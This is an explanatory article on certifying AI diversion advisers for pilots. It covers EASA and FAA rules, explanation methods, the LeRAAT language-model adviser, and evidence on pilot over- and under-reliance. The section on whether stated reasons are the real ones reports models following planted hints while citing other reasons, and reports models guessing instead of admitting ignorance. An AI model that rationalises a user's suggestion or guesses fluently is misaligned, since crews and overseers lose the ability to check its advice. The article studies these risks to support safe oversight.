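EASA plans to introduce formal rules in two steps. On 10 November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. It would initially limit how safety-critical these systems can be, and it would not allow them to keep learning in operation. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses.

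A second proposal is supposed to apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned it for 2026, but EASA had not released it by September. Proposed Issue 3 of EASA's concept paper, a separate draft guidance document, is dated 3 June 2026. According to EASA, it is the last concept paper planned under the current roadmap.

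The rulemaking also connects aviation to the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, including rules on data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that these requirements apply to aircraft through aviation rules rather than through a separate approval under the Act. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to this part of the Act.

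The FAA proceeds more case by case. It expects its existing regulations to be adequate for frozen models, because they already require equipment to perform its intended function and limit the effects of failures. It considers the detailed guidance on software and hardware inadequate, so it uses an issue paper to decide what evidence each project needs. It wants to gain experience first with experimental aircraft, small drones and less critical functions. In its 2024 roadmap, which still appears to be current, the FAA also rejects EASA's language of teamwork. It writes that AI "cannot be a copilot" and deliberately avoids speaking of trust in AI.

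Both regulators expect to draw on industry standards, but the most important one for learned systems is late. SAE International and EUROCAE set up their joint committee in 2019. They reported that the first SAE ballot on the draft closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and that they aimed to publish in June 2026. A panel at a symposium in April 2026 was still called "The first AI Standard is on its Way" (EUROCAE, 2026). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June, listed the standard as under development, and there is no sign that it has appeared since.

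The first issue of the standard will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, and developers will not be able to use it above Level C. It will cover how developers build and test a network but not human factors, so other rules will have to address how the network's advice affects pilots. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, listed the end of 2026 as the target for a separate report on human factors.

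### What the evidence gives a pilot

Suppose a diversion adviser has passed all these checks, and its first choice was acceptable in 99% of test cases. This is a good reason for an airline to install it and for pilots to take its recommendations seriously. But the captain with the stroke patient needs to know whether tonight's recommendation is acceptable, and an average over the domain isn't enough to determine that.

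Pilots already follow some systems without knowing the reasons for their instructions, as when a collision avoidance system issues a command to climb. The FAA notes that developers used machine learning for the risk models in the latest generation of these systems. Evidence of performance can be enough for collision avoidance, because the crew has only seconds to respond and usually has less information about the other aircraft than the system does. In a diversion, the crew may have information that the adviser lacks, for example that the local hospital can't treat strokes, and they need the reasons for its recommendation to judge how much that matters.

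EASA wants monitoring, training, and explanations for pilots in addition to good test performance, and the early systems are supposed to have limited safety impact. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named alerts for runway overruns and then the detection of other traffic as possible first approvals. Statistical evidence suits these tasks well because testers can check whether an aircraft stopped in time or whether another aircraft was there. When a system recommends an airport, they have no comparable way to check whether it was the best choice.

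Restricting advisers to less critical functions also works less well than it seems. Engineers classify a function by what happens if it fails, and a bad recommendation does little harm if the pilots notice it. An applicant could therefore argue that a diversion adviser belongs at Level C or below. But pilots who can't follow how the adviser ranked the airports are less likely to notice a wrong ranking, which weakens the case for the lower level.

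EASA applies a similar principle to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on that output unchecked in a safety-related activity. EASA also warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. In the cockpit, independent verification would mean that the crew works out for itself where to land and uses the adviser only as a second opinion.

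Some of the certification evidence could still help pilots. A manual that gave test results by condition, and stated that only 30 cases involved short, wet runways, would be more useful to the captain than an overall figure of 99%. The display could also show the time of the weather report used for each ranking. A captain who had just heard that the runway was dry would then know that the network had used an older report, but not how much the wet runway had counted against the nearer airport.

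## What an explanation can tell a pilot in the time available

A captain who wants to know how much a wet runway counted against an airport needs an explanation of that one ranking. Nobody can get this by inspecting a deep network's weights, so developers use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the network has given its output. Many of these methods vary the network's inputs and record how the score changes. They therefore work on almost any network, including the two-unit one that ranked airports A and B.

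### How much each input moved the score

Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs. One well-known version uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. In this case the inputs are the team. The method starts from a baseline, changes the inputs one at a time to their actual values, and notes how far the score moves at each step. The size of a step depends on which inputs have already changed, so the method averages over every possible order:

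φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of input i, and n is the number of inputs. S is a set of inputs that have already changed, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. The sum runs over every such set that leaves out i. v(S) is the network's score when the inputs in S have their actual values and the others keep their baseline values. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

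With a crosswind of 16 knots at B, the toy network scored B at 5.2 and A at 5.5. To see why B lost, we can take A as the baseline and B as the actual case. Three inputs give eight mixtures of the two airports:

| Values taken from B | Fuel | Crosswind | Margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Airport A) | 6 | 1.0 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Fuel | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Crosswind | 6 | 1.6 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Margin | 6 | 1.0 | 9 | 8.5 |
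| Fuel and crosswind | 4.5 | 1.6 | 3 | −0.8 |
| Fuel and margin | 4.5 | 1.0 | 9 | 7.0 |
| Crosswind and margin | 6 | 1.6 | 9 | 7.3 |
| All (Airport B) | 4.5 | 1.6 | 9 | 5.2 |

If crosswind changes first, as it does in two of the six possible orders, the score falls by 3.3, from 5.5 to 2.2. If it changes last, as it does in two others, the score falls by 1.8. In the remaining two orders crosswind changes second, and the score falls by 4.8 if fuel changed first or by 1.2 if runway margin did. Crosswind's Shapley value is the average over all six orders, −(2 × 3.3 + 2 × 1.8 + 4.8 + 1.2) / 6, or −2.7. The same calculation gives −1.95 for fuel and +4.35 for runway margin. The three values add up to −0.3, the difference between B's score and A's.

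A display could turn this into a sentence: B's longer runway counted strongly in its favour, but its crosswind and lower fuel together counted slightly more against it. This correctly describes what the network did, which the captain did not know before.

But the numbers depend on the baseline. If the baseline is B itself at 14 knots, only the crosswind differs, so crosswind gets the whole drop of 1.0 point and the other two inputs get zero. A captain needs this calculation to see why B has just dropped down the list, but needs the earlier one, with A as the baseline, to see why B is worse than A. The display has to make clear which comparison it shows.

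An input's Shapley value can also change while the input stays the same. Against the same baseline, A, the values at 14 knots are −1.5 for crosswind, −1.75 for fuel and +3.95 for margin. At 16 knots, the value for fuel is −1.95 and the value for margin is +4.35, although neither the fuel nor the runway has changed, because unit 2 combines all three inputs. A pilot watching the values in flight could easily conclude that the fuel situation at B had got worse.

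Airport C shows a more serious limit. Its runway is 200 metres too short, yet the network scored it at 7.0 and ranked it first. Compared with A, its Shapley values are about +2.2 for fuel, +2.2 for the lack of crosswind and −2.8 for the runway. These figures correctly account for C's lead of 1.5 points, but the ranking is still wrong, because an aircraft that landed there would run off the end of the runway. Shapley values measure how much each input moved the score, and the score may be wrong. In this case a pilot who saw the negative runway margin would reject the airport at once. But if the network had no input for runway length, the explanation would leave it out.

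Exact calculation also becomes expensive. Twenty inputs give more than a million mixtures, so practical tools usually work from a sample and produce estimates.

### Near misses, past cases and confidence

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the answer. With a crosswind of 16 knots, B would tie with A if the crosswind fell to about 15.6 knots, if the aircraft could land there with another minute and a half of fuel, or if the runway were 30 metres longer. These small differences make it obvious that the ranking is almost a tie, which is hard to see from the Shapley values. The crew can also check the next wind report, which may well be below 15.6 knots. Developers still have to decide which of the many possible counterfactuals to show, and the one about the runway doesn't help a crew in flight because they can't change its length.

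Counterfactual explanations suit what pilots have asked for. Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021), in *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, interviewed four experienced pilots, who wanted reasons especially when a system's suggestion differed from what they expected. A captain who favours option B wants to know why the system prefers option A to B, and would find a general account of A's merits less useful.

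Another method shows similar past cases. The display might show a diversion from two winters ago, with a 17-knot crosswind, in which the crew chose the nearer airport. This format is familiar to pilots, who already learn from accounts of other flights. But a separate search picks the case, using a measure of similarity that the developers chose, and the network may have learned to make its recommendation from quite different flights.

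An AI adviser's stated confidence can help a crew decide how much checking a recommendation needs, although it gives no reasons for the recommendation. EASA wants systems to be able to indicate confidence in their outputs, and wants pilots to learn procedures for handling that information, which takes effort to use. One pilot in the 2021 interviews pointed out that a captain can talk to a young co-pilot to find out what to expect, and asked how an AI would show how good it is.

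### What EASA expects of an explanation

EASA's March 2024 guidance, the *Concept Paper*, defines operational explainability as understandable information for users on how a system reached its results. It proposes five attributes that developers and regulators can use to assess explainability.

An explanation is understandable if it is clear and unambiguous to the person who has to act on it. *Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS* (Würfel and Flemisch, 2024) describes an airport adviser that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built and tested with seven airline pilots in a simulator. Small green and red arrows showed whether a factor was more or less important to the AI, but some pilots took them for trends, as if the weather or the fuel were about to get better or worse. Pilots also disagreed about the color red, which some read as "out of limits"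 and others as something the AI considered bad. The pilots generally said they could understand the information, so the display was otherwise usable, but a crew that misreads an arrow in an emergency will not know it.

An explanation is relevant if the pilot can use it to judge whether the recommendation is appropriate. EASA suggests including the system's goal, the weight of each factor, any trade-off between cost and risk, and the sources of the data. It notes that two pilots may get their weather information from different sources and need to know which source the other used.

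EASA wants developers to set an explanation's level of abstraction, or amount of detail, according to the task, the pilot's expertise, the situation and the pilot's general trust in the system. It observes that a pilot who trusts the system may accept fewer details. That is true, but it is a doubtful basis for a design, because a pilot who trusts the system too much would then see the least evidence against its advice.

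Timeliness concerns when the explanation arrives and whether the pilot can ask for more. The last attribute, validity, matters most for a black box. EASA requires developers to ensure that each explanation is valid, but the 2024 text describes possible ways to comply only for the other four attributes.

The need for explanations depends on the level of AI. At Level 1A, EASA sees no need to go beyond existing display rules, because the pilot's work stays the same. At Level 1B, which includes assistants that propose the best diversion, pilots need explanations to decide what to do with the advice. At Level 2A, they need explanations to cooperate with a system that also acts, and at Level 2B, to negotiate and argue with it. At Level 3A, a person needs enough information to override the system, and at Level 3B, there is no user to inform.

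### In training, in flight or afterwards

Pilots can learn much of what they need before take-off. Crews who know from training how a system works can often explain its behaviour themselves, which EASA calls latent explainability. For example, a crew that has seen in the simulator how sharply the toy network reacts to crosswinds above 15 knots will suspect the wind when B suddenly drops below A.

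EASA wants the system to inform pilots before it does anything that affects the flight. For example, a system that could lower the landing gear would need to inform the crew before doing so, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft performs. Information with long-term consequences can come while the system is acting. In an urgent situation, the explanation may have to come afterwards. Pilots can also ask for one later to fill gaps in their understanding.

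A committee of the US National Academies reached a similar view in *Human-AI Teaming: State-of-the-Art and Research Needs* (2022). It distinguishes explanations, which give the reasons for a past output, from display transparency, which keeps the user aware of what the system is doing now. The committee believes that people under time pressure will mostly decide from the display, while explanations will mainly improve their understanding for the next occasion. It also reports that some researchers want more information in real time, because systems that keep learning will change from what users learned about them in training. Others think that users under pressure are too busy to review a system's performance, so explanations have to come before or after the event. The first argument is weaker for the frozen models that EASA's guidance covers, because what pilots learn in training remains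 true until the developer releases a new version.

*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University paper about an experimental adviser for pilots, describes two simulated flights that show how much the available time matters.

In one scenario, an Airbus A320neo is on final approach to Seattle in poor weather when two hydraulic pumps fail. LeRAAT advises the pilot to land despite weaker controls and brakes, because more systems may fail if the flight continues. If the aircraft is 1,000 feet above the ground and descending at 700 feet per minute, it will touch down in less than 90 seconds. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words per minute, a 200-word explanation would take 80 seconds to hear, and the pilots also have to fly the aircraft and talk to each other. A shorter explanation, such as "Land, because more systems may fail if you stay airborne", would take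 about four seconds.

The short explanation leaves out whether the aircraft can still stop on the runway with weaker brakes. A longer one could cover this but would arrive too late to be useful. The crew would benefit more from seeing the stopping distance next to the runway length, and from having learned in training whether the adviser accounts for braking.

In the other flight, the same type of aircraft is cruising from Miami to San Francisco at about 32,000 feet when the pilot notices that one wing tank holds much less fuel than the other. LeRAAT identifies a possible leak and lists airports for a diversion. The cause matters because feeding fuel across from the fuller side can correct an ordinary imbalance, but if there is a leak, it can send more fuel there.

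During a suspected fuel leak the crew has minutes, and an explanation can give them a claim to check. If the aircraft left with 17 tonnes of fuel, the engines have burned 8 and the tanks now hold 8.2, then 0.8 tonnes are unaccounted for. The pilots can confirm all three figures from their own instruments and paperwork, then ask why the adviser ranks one airport above another. But six facts about each of five airports would give them 30 items to compare, which is close to the work the adviser was supposed to save, and a leak keeps reducing the number of airports within reach. It would be sensible to show one main reason for each airport and the rest on request.

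*A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant, tried by air traffic controllers, that suggests the order in which aircraft use a runway and explains its suggestions on demand. If an arriving aircraft speeds up, the assistant can indicate that the gap for a take-off has become too small, which is about as much as a busy controller needs. But some users found the different levels of explanation unclear, and some missed the arrows that marked a new order, so they might not have known to ask for an explanation.

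### An adviser that explains itself in sentences

LeRAAT uses a language model, so its advice can include reasons in ordinary sentences without a separate explanation method. Pilots can also ask it questions. In the fuel scenario, for example, the pilot could ask how long the remaining fuel would last.

The adviser runs alongside the X-Plane flight simulator and waits until a warning appears or the pilot asks something. It collects the flight data and failure messages, and looks up the weather and runways at nearby airports. It also searches the aircraft's manuals, which the developers have cut into short, overlapping passages. The software represents the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers and retrieves the ten closest to the query. It sends all of this to the language model, GPT-4o in the original version, with an instruction to answer concisely.

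The system retrieves passages from the manual because language models can produce false statements that sound plausible. The passages also offer some traceability, which a neural network's weights don't, because a pilot can compare the advice with the passage if the display shows it. Even if the two match, the passage may not have determined the advice, and the search might have retrieved the procedure for a different failure.

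Three professional pilots flew both scenarios and commented on the advice. All three valued LeRAAT's ability to assess nearby airports. One, who flies the A320, said other systems fail to bring together "where you are, where you can go, and for which reasons". Schlichting and colleagues noticed that pilots who followed the advice resolved the situation faster than those who did not, though they concede that speed is not necessarily a measure of success. With only three pilots, the difference could easily be due to chance. They also report no scenario in which the adviser was wrong, so the trial cannot show whether the explanations would have helped pilots notice bad advice.

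The pilots unanimously asked for voice communication instead of typing. They also wanted the system to have more information about runway directions and NOTAMs. This information matters because an explanation based on incomplete data can mislead even if every reason it gives is true. Without NOTAMs, LeRAAT could recommend an airport for its long runway, good weather and short distance even though the runway was closed.

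### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. They can test this by planting a hint in the question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that suggesting a wrong answer or changing the order of multiple-choice options can have this effect.

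In a cockpit, the hint could come from the captain, who might ask, "We're thinking of B. Where should we land?" The model might recommend B because the captain mentioned it, but justify the choice with the runway and the hospital. The crew would then mistake their own idea for a second opinion.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites more favourable evidence from two 2025 studies, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A model that has to work through the fuel for five airports step by step will probably show calculations it actually used, but it may not need such steps to form a simple preference between two airports. The same review cites a 2026 finding that models often keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

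Newer models may do better, but it is hard to say by how much. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which models trained to reason at length before answering were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but that comparison used only one type of hint on one multiple-choice test. The effect of size is even less clear, because two of these reviews report opposite results from the same 2023 experiments, one that larger models were more faithful and the other that they were less so.

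Developers can test a stated reason by changing the factor it cites, much as they would with a counterfactual for the toy network. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes tests that alter, in the prompt, the factors cited as decisive in a model's reasoning and check whether its answer changes as the reasoning implies. If an adviser rejected B because of the crosswind, it should reconsider B when the wind is calm. The paper also suggests using such tests in training to make models' reasoning more faithful. A crew with time to spare could try one by hand, but on final approach they would have to accept the reason without testing it.

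### Guessing without saying so

A model may also have no good basis for its answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether language models recognise the gaps in their knowledge. The original version had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the test, reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer when it doesn't know.

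The rates differ widely. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The firm revised the test in October, and all these figures come from the revised version, so they are not comparable with earlier ones.

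The rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, which leaves 42 in every hundred. At a rate of 11%, it would guess wrongly on about five of these and decline the other 37. A model with the same accuracy but a rate of 50% would guess wrongly on 21. Models that know more are not necessarily less prone to guessing, as GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model on the test.

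The questions test a model's general knowledge, not its performance in a cockpit. An adviser like LeRAAT has manuals and live data to work from, so it should need to guess less often. It would be most likely to guess when the manuals don't cover the situation, for example after an unusual combination of failures. The crew would also have the most trouble spotting a mistake then, because the guess would be worded as fluently as a fact from the manual.

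### Informing pilots or persuading them

Pilots want explanations, and explanations can also expose a bad input, such as an old weather report, that a ranking alone can't reveal. They also give two pilots something specific to discuss. Würfel and Flemisch noticed better joint decisions when two pilots used the DLR adviser as a crew, though they haven't yet tested this properly. The National Academies committee cites a 2016 experiment in which information about an AI agent's reasoning made people 11% better at accepting its good suggestions and 12% better at rejecting its bad ones.

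The argument against explanations is that they can raise trust without telling the user anything new. The committee cites studies that found this effect and warns that it can lead people to rely on a system too much (see the next section). It also points out that a system that talks "like a pilot" can earn a pilot's trust regardless of what it says. This warning applies more to language models, which are very good at adopting a profession's vocabulary, than to a table of Shapley values, which few pilots would find persuasive.

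Both effects are real, and which is stronger probably depends on what the explanation contains. "B has a crosswind of 16 knots, and if that fell below 15.6, A would rank second" gives the crew a number to compare with the latest wind report. "A offers the best overall balance of safety and operational factors" sounds more like a colleague but contains nothing they could check. To find out which kind of explanation is better, researchers would have to give crews some wrong recommendations and count how many they catch with each kind, and with no explanation. Asking pilots which they prefer would not answer that question.

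## How pilots come to rely on advice too much or too little

A pilot over-relies on an adviser by following a wrong recommendation and under-relies on it by rejecting a right one. A captain can do both on one flight, for example by accepting a ranking based on an old report of a wet runway and later dismissing a correct warning about fuel.

Trust is an attitude, and researchers often treat reliance as the behaviour that results from it, according to *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support for industrial tasks. They have not agreed on a correct rate of acceptance, so they usually judge reliance by whether the advice was right. A pilot who accepts 95% of recommendations may have rejected exactly the bad ones or only good ones, so the acceptance rate alone does not show whether the pilot relied on the advice appropriately.

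Ideally, pilots have calibrated trust, which matches what a system can and cannot do. Miller, Holley and colleagues (2025), in *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck*, recall that pilots did not fully trust the first ground proximity warning systems, which became mandatory on US airliners in 1974. These systems could only detect the ground directly below the aircraft, so they gave no warning of a mountain ahead. The pilots' limited trust was reasonable, and an improved version in the 1990s dealt with their objection. The limits of a deep network that ranks airports are much harder to state in a sentence that pilots can remember.

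Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues distinguish two ways of trusting a system too much. A complacent person checks an automated system too rarely and notices a failure late or not at all. A person with automation bias uses the system's suggestion instead of looking for information and analysing it. Automation bias is the more obvious danger with a diversion adviser, because the crew asks for advice just when they would otherwise start gathering facts. Pilots who trust the system too little and check everything it does have more work than they would without it.

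### How a pilot can make a good adviser's results worse

An illustrative example shows how small errors of judgement add up. An adviser is right 95% of the time. The pilot accepts 97% of its right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones. Over 10,000 recommendations, this gives:

| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision right | 9,215 (accepted) | 200 (corrected) |
| Final decision wrong | 285 (rejected) | 300 (followed) |

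The team makes 9,415 right decisions, or 94.15%, slightly worse than the 95% the adviser would achieve alone, because the pilot corrects 200 errors but introduces 285.

To find the break-even point, let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *a* the share of right ones that the pilot accepts, and *c* the share of wrong ones that the pilot corrects:

Team accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × c

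The team does better than the adviser alone if this is greater than *p*, which means that:

c > p × (1 − a) / (1 − p) = 0.95 × 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.57

The pilot therefore has to correct more than 57% of the adviser's errors.

The more accurate the adviser, the harder it is for a pilot to improve on it. If the adviser were right 99% of the time and the pilot still rejected 3% of its right answers, the pilot would have to correct 297% of its errors to match the adviser working alone, which is impossible. Even correcting every error would bring the team to only 97.03%.

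These figures assume that every recommendation is simply right or wrong and that the pilot's two rates stay the same from case to case. They count an error as corrected only if the pilot finds the right answer, which takes more than rejecting the wrong one. They also assume that a pilot who rejects a right answer always ends up with a wrong one, but in a diversion the pilot's own choice might be just as acceptable. If that were true of half the 285 rejections, the team would be right about 95.6% of the time, more often than the adviser alone.

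The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious. A needless rejection might add twenty minutes to the flight and use some extra fuel, while a bad recommendation could send the aircraft to a runway that is too short. The pilot blocks 200 bad recommendations and needlessly rejects 285 good ones, so the pilot's involvement reduces the total harm if following a bad recommendation would do more than about 1.4 times as much damage as a needless rejection. That seems likely for the worst errors. The example is therefore a poor argument for removing the pilot, but it does show that having a pilot check the advice doesn't guarantee better decisions. Schoeffer (2023) similarly argues that people can be the last line of defence against AI failures only if they can correct those failures.

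An airline might also compare the team with a pilot who has no adviser. If that pilot would be right 90% of the time, the adviser is worth having even though the team does worse than the adviser alone.

### Why the errors are hard to spot

A pilot can notice a bad recommendation because the answer looks odd or because the reason for it is wrong. If the adviser recommends Airport C, where the runway is 200 metres too short, any pilot who sees the runway length can notice the error. A network biased toward company bases will usually recommend a reasonable-looking airport, so only the reason would reveal the error, and an opaque adviser gives the pilot no reliable way to see it.

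This could produce a correction rate like the one in the example. If half of the adviser's errors look odd, and the pilot catches 80% of those and none of the others, the pilot catches 40% of all errors. To get above 57%, the pilot would also have to catch more than a third of the errors that look plausible, which means working out independently where to land and comparing that answer with the adviser's.

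Pilots seem unwilling either to trust an AI blindly or to check every recommendation it makes. Professional pilots said so in interviews, which Zhang and Reicherts (2025) review in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* along with other studies that Zhang took part in. Both positions are understandable, but they are hard to reconcile when the adviser doesn't indicate which recommendations need checking.

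Rare errors make the problem worse because pilots get little practice at spotting them. With an adviser that is right 95% of the time, about 36% of pilots would see no error in their first 20 recommendations. With one that is right 99% of the time, about 82% would see none. These pilots would have no experience of what a bad recommendation looks like, and the adviser's perfect record so far would seem to justify checking it less.

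Pilots who do disagree with the adviser may also become too reluctant to do so. In the example, the pilot overrules the adviser 485 times, not counting cases where one wrong answer replaces another. The adviser was right in 285 of these cases, or 59%. A pilot who found this out might sensibly disagree less often, but would then correct fewer of the real errors too. Miller and colleagues describe a related problem, which the human factors researcher Mica Endsley calls the automation conundrum. The more reliable automation seems, the less closely people monitor it and the less likely they are to take over when they should.

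Some experimental evidence suggests that over-reliance grows with use. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) suspected that the long series of tasks typical of laboratory studies might make people complacent. But Zhang and Reicherts report that over-reliance also increased when people used an AI in short sessions spread over a longer period. This is closer to how pilots would use an adviser, although they would use a diversion adviser even less often.

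### What pilots say about trusting AI

Miller and colleagues surveyed 220 pilots online between November 2024 and August 2025. Of these, 41% were airline captains, 34% were first officers and 12% were flight instructors. The table combines "strongly agree" with "agree", and "strongly disagree" with "disagree". Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| The pilot... | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
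|---|---|---|---|
| trusts AI to assist with pilot tasks | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| is confident that AI can make accurate and timely decisions on the flight deck | 35% | 39% | 27% |
| is confident in the safety and reliability of AI | 33% | 39% | 29% |
| finds it important to understand how AI makes decisions | 79% | 15% | 6% |
| finds training on the specific AI system important | 83% | 13% | 5% |
| finds it important to stay informed and be able to override AI | 93% | 6% | 1% |
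| would trust AI to prevent a mistake without the pilot's intervention | 25% | 39% | 36% |
| would trust an AI's decision as much as a human's | 17% | 36% | 47% |

The paper's text gives a more positive picture, for example that 73% of pilots believe AI can make accurate and timely decisions. But that 73% includes pilots who gave neutral answers. Without them the figure is 35%, so many pilots have apparently not made up their minds.

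About half of the surveyed pilots trust AI to help them, but only one in six would trust its decisions as much as a human's. This suggests that under-reliance could be at least as common as over-reliance when airlines first introduce an adviser. Most respondents fly for airlines, so the results reflect airline crews' attitudes better than a laboratory study of students could. But the survey's introduction gave a ground proximity warning system as an example of simple AI, so some pilots may have been thinking of that rather than a deep network. Only 61% said they saw a clear distinction between AI and automation. A survey also can't measure how the same pilots would respond to a wrong recommendation at night with a sick passenger on board.

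### How people respond to wrong advice

To measure reliance, researchers have to give people some wrong advice and record what they do. Few such experiments involve pilots, apart from the work on diversions (see the next section).

In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) tested 34 volunteers with an average age of about 26. The volunteers looked at noisy pictures of things such as boats, dogs and chairs, and had six seconds to choose one of four answers. They then saw an AI model's answer, which was right about 80% of the time, and decided again. In half of the trials, a heatmap also showed which parts of the picture had most influenced the model's answer. The volunteers wore caps that recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG), which the researchers used to sort the decisions into low and high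 mental workload.

People with AI support were more accurate than either the people or the model alone when workload was low, but less accurate than the model alone when it was high, as in the 95% example. At high workload, the odds that a person would reject wrong advice were about a tenth of those at low workload. People were no more likely to adopt right advice, so they had not simply started to accept everything. They seem to have become worse at judging when to switch.

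The heatmaps made no significant difference at either workload level. One reason may be that a heatmap often highlights a sensible part of the picture even when the model's answer is wrong. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, a related study by Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, found that explanations based on input features did reduce over-reliance, but only for easy decisions. Both results suggest that such explanations are least useful when people most need help.

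The volunteers had six seconds to recognise a blurred object such as a chair, which is very different from choosing an airport. They had no professional training, no colleague to consult and no way to gather more information, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to airline crews. The direction might, since the hard pictures, like many diversions, were hard because more than one answer seemed plausible. The volunteers also had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, which earlier research had found to reduce over-reliance. A crew that sees the recommendation first would lack that protection.

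Another experiment compared two ways of presenting the same explanations. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people to check 20 alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. The system was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. One group of 19 saw only the system's verdict, another could explore the explanations on a dashboard, and a third could ask a language model about the explanations. Everyone decided once before using the interface and once afterwards.

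| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the system's verdict when it was right and they had been wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final decisions that were right | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Explanations reduced under-reliance and increased over-reliance. Accuracy still improved because the system was right more often than wrong. But the group that talked to the language model did hardly better than the 70% they would have scored by accepting every verdict. They rated the explanations slightly more useful than the dashboard group did, 4.10 against 3.90, and reported almost the same level of trust. An airline that asked only which interface people liked would have missed the difference in how they handled wrong verdicts.

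The statistical tests compared all three groups at once, so they do not show that the conversation was worse than the dashboard. Each participant also saw only six wrong verdicts. The participants had experience with AI but were not recruited as drone operators, and they checked the alerts after the event rather than during a flight. The result is still a reason for caution about advisers that talk to pilots, since pilots in the LeRAAT trial unanimously asked for voice communication.

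### Errors that are hard to predict

Pilots can judge colleagues partly by generalising from what they have seen. A first officer who has just planned a complicated diversion correctly can presumably also read a wind report. It is less safe to generalise this way about an adviser built on a language model.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to get all four variants right four times each. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, falling from 97.8% to 92.4%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%.

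Part of this drop occurs because 16 answers leave more room for a mistake than one. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers had independently had a 97.8% chance of being right, it would have got all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions, which it usually got wrong every time.

The results would give a pilot little help in predicting those errors. For the 12 best models, most groups with any wrong answer had a problem with only one of the four variants, so an error on one question was a weak sign of an error on the next. How hard people found a task was also a poor guide to how the models would do. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models had much more trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures. About 40% of the failures that the researchers classified were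 near misses, such as a count that was off by one. A pilot could just as easily overlook a runway length with one wrong digit.

The researchers chose questions that some model had got wrong, and none of them were about aviation, so the scores do not show how often models fail in ordinary use. A frozen network that ranks airports would also normally give the same answer to the same inputs. But it can give different answers to similar inputs, as the two-unit network did when it changed its recommendation between 15 and 16 knots of crosswind.

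### Trust based on explanations

Researchers and regulators disagree about what should give pilots confidence in an adviser. One answer is explanations, which most of the surveyed pilots would probably favour, since 79% found it important to understand how AI makes decisions. In principle, explanations could also address the main weakness of an opaque adviser by exposing errors that look plausible.

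Experiments give only limited support to the view that explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. Cau (2025) describes the evidence on feature-based explanations as inconclusive. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) cites studies in which people who received wrong advice from explainable systems made worse decisions on average than they would have made without AI. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* cites studies that link more elaborate explanations to stronger over-reliance.

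Supporters can reply that many of these explanations took too much effort to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports research suggesting that people make fewer wrong decisions when the effort and benefits of engaging with an explanation change. This is a good argument for explanations pilots can check quickly, such as a crosswind figure, but these don't help when they leave out the reason for an error.

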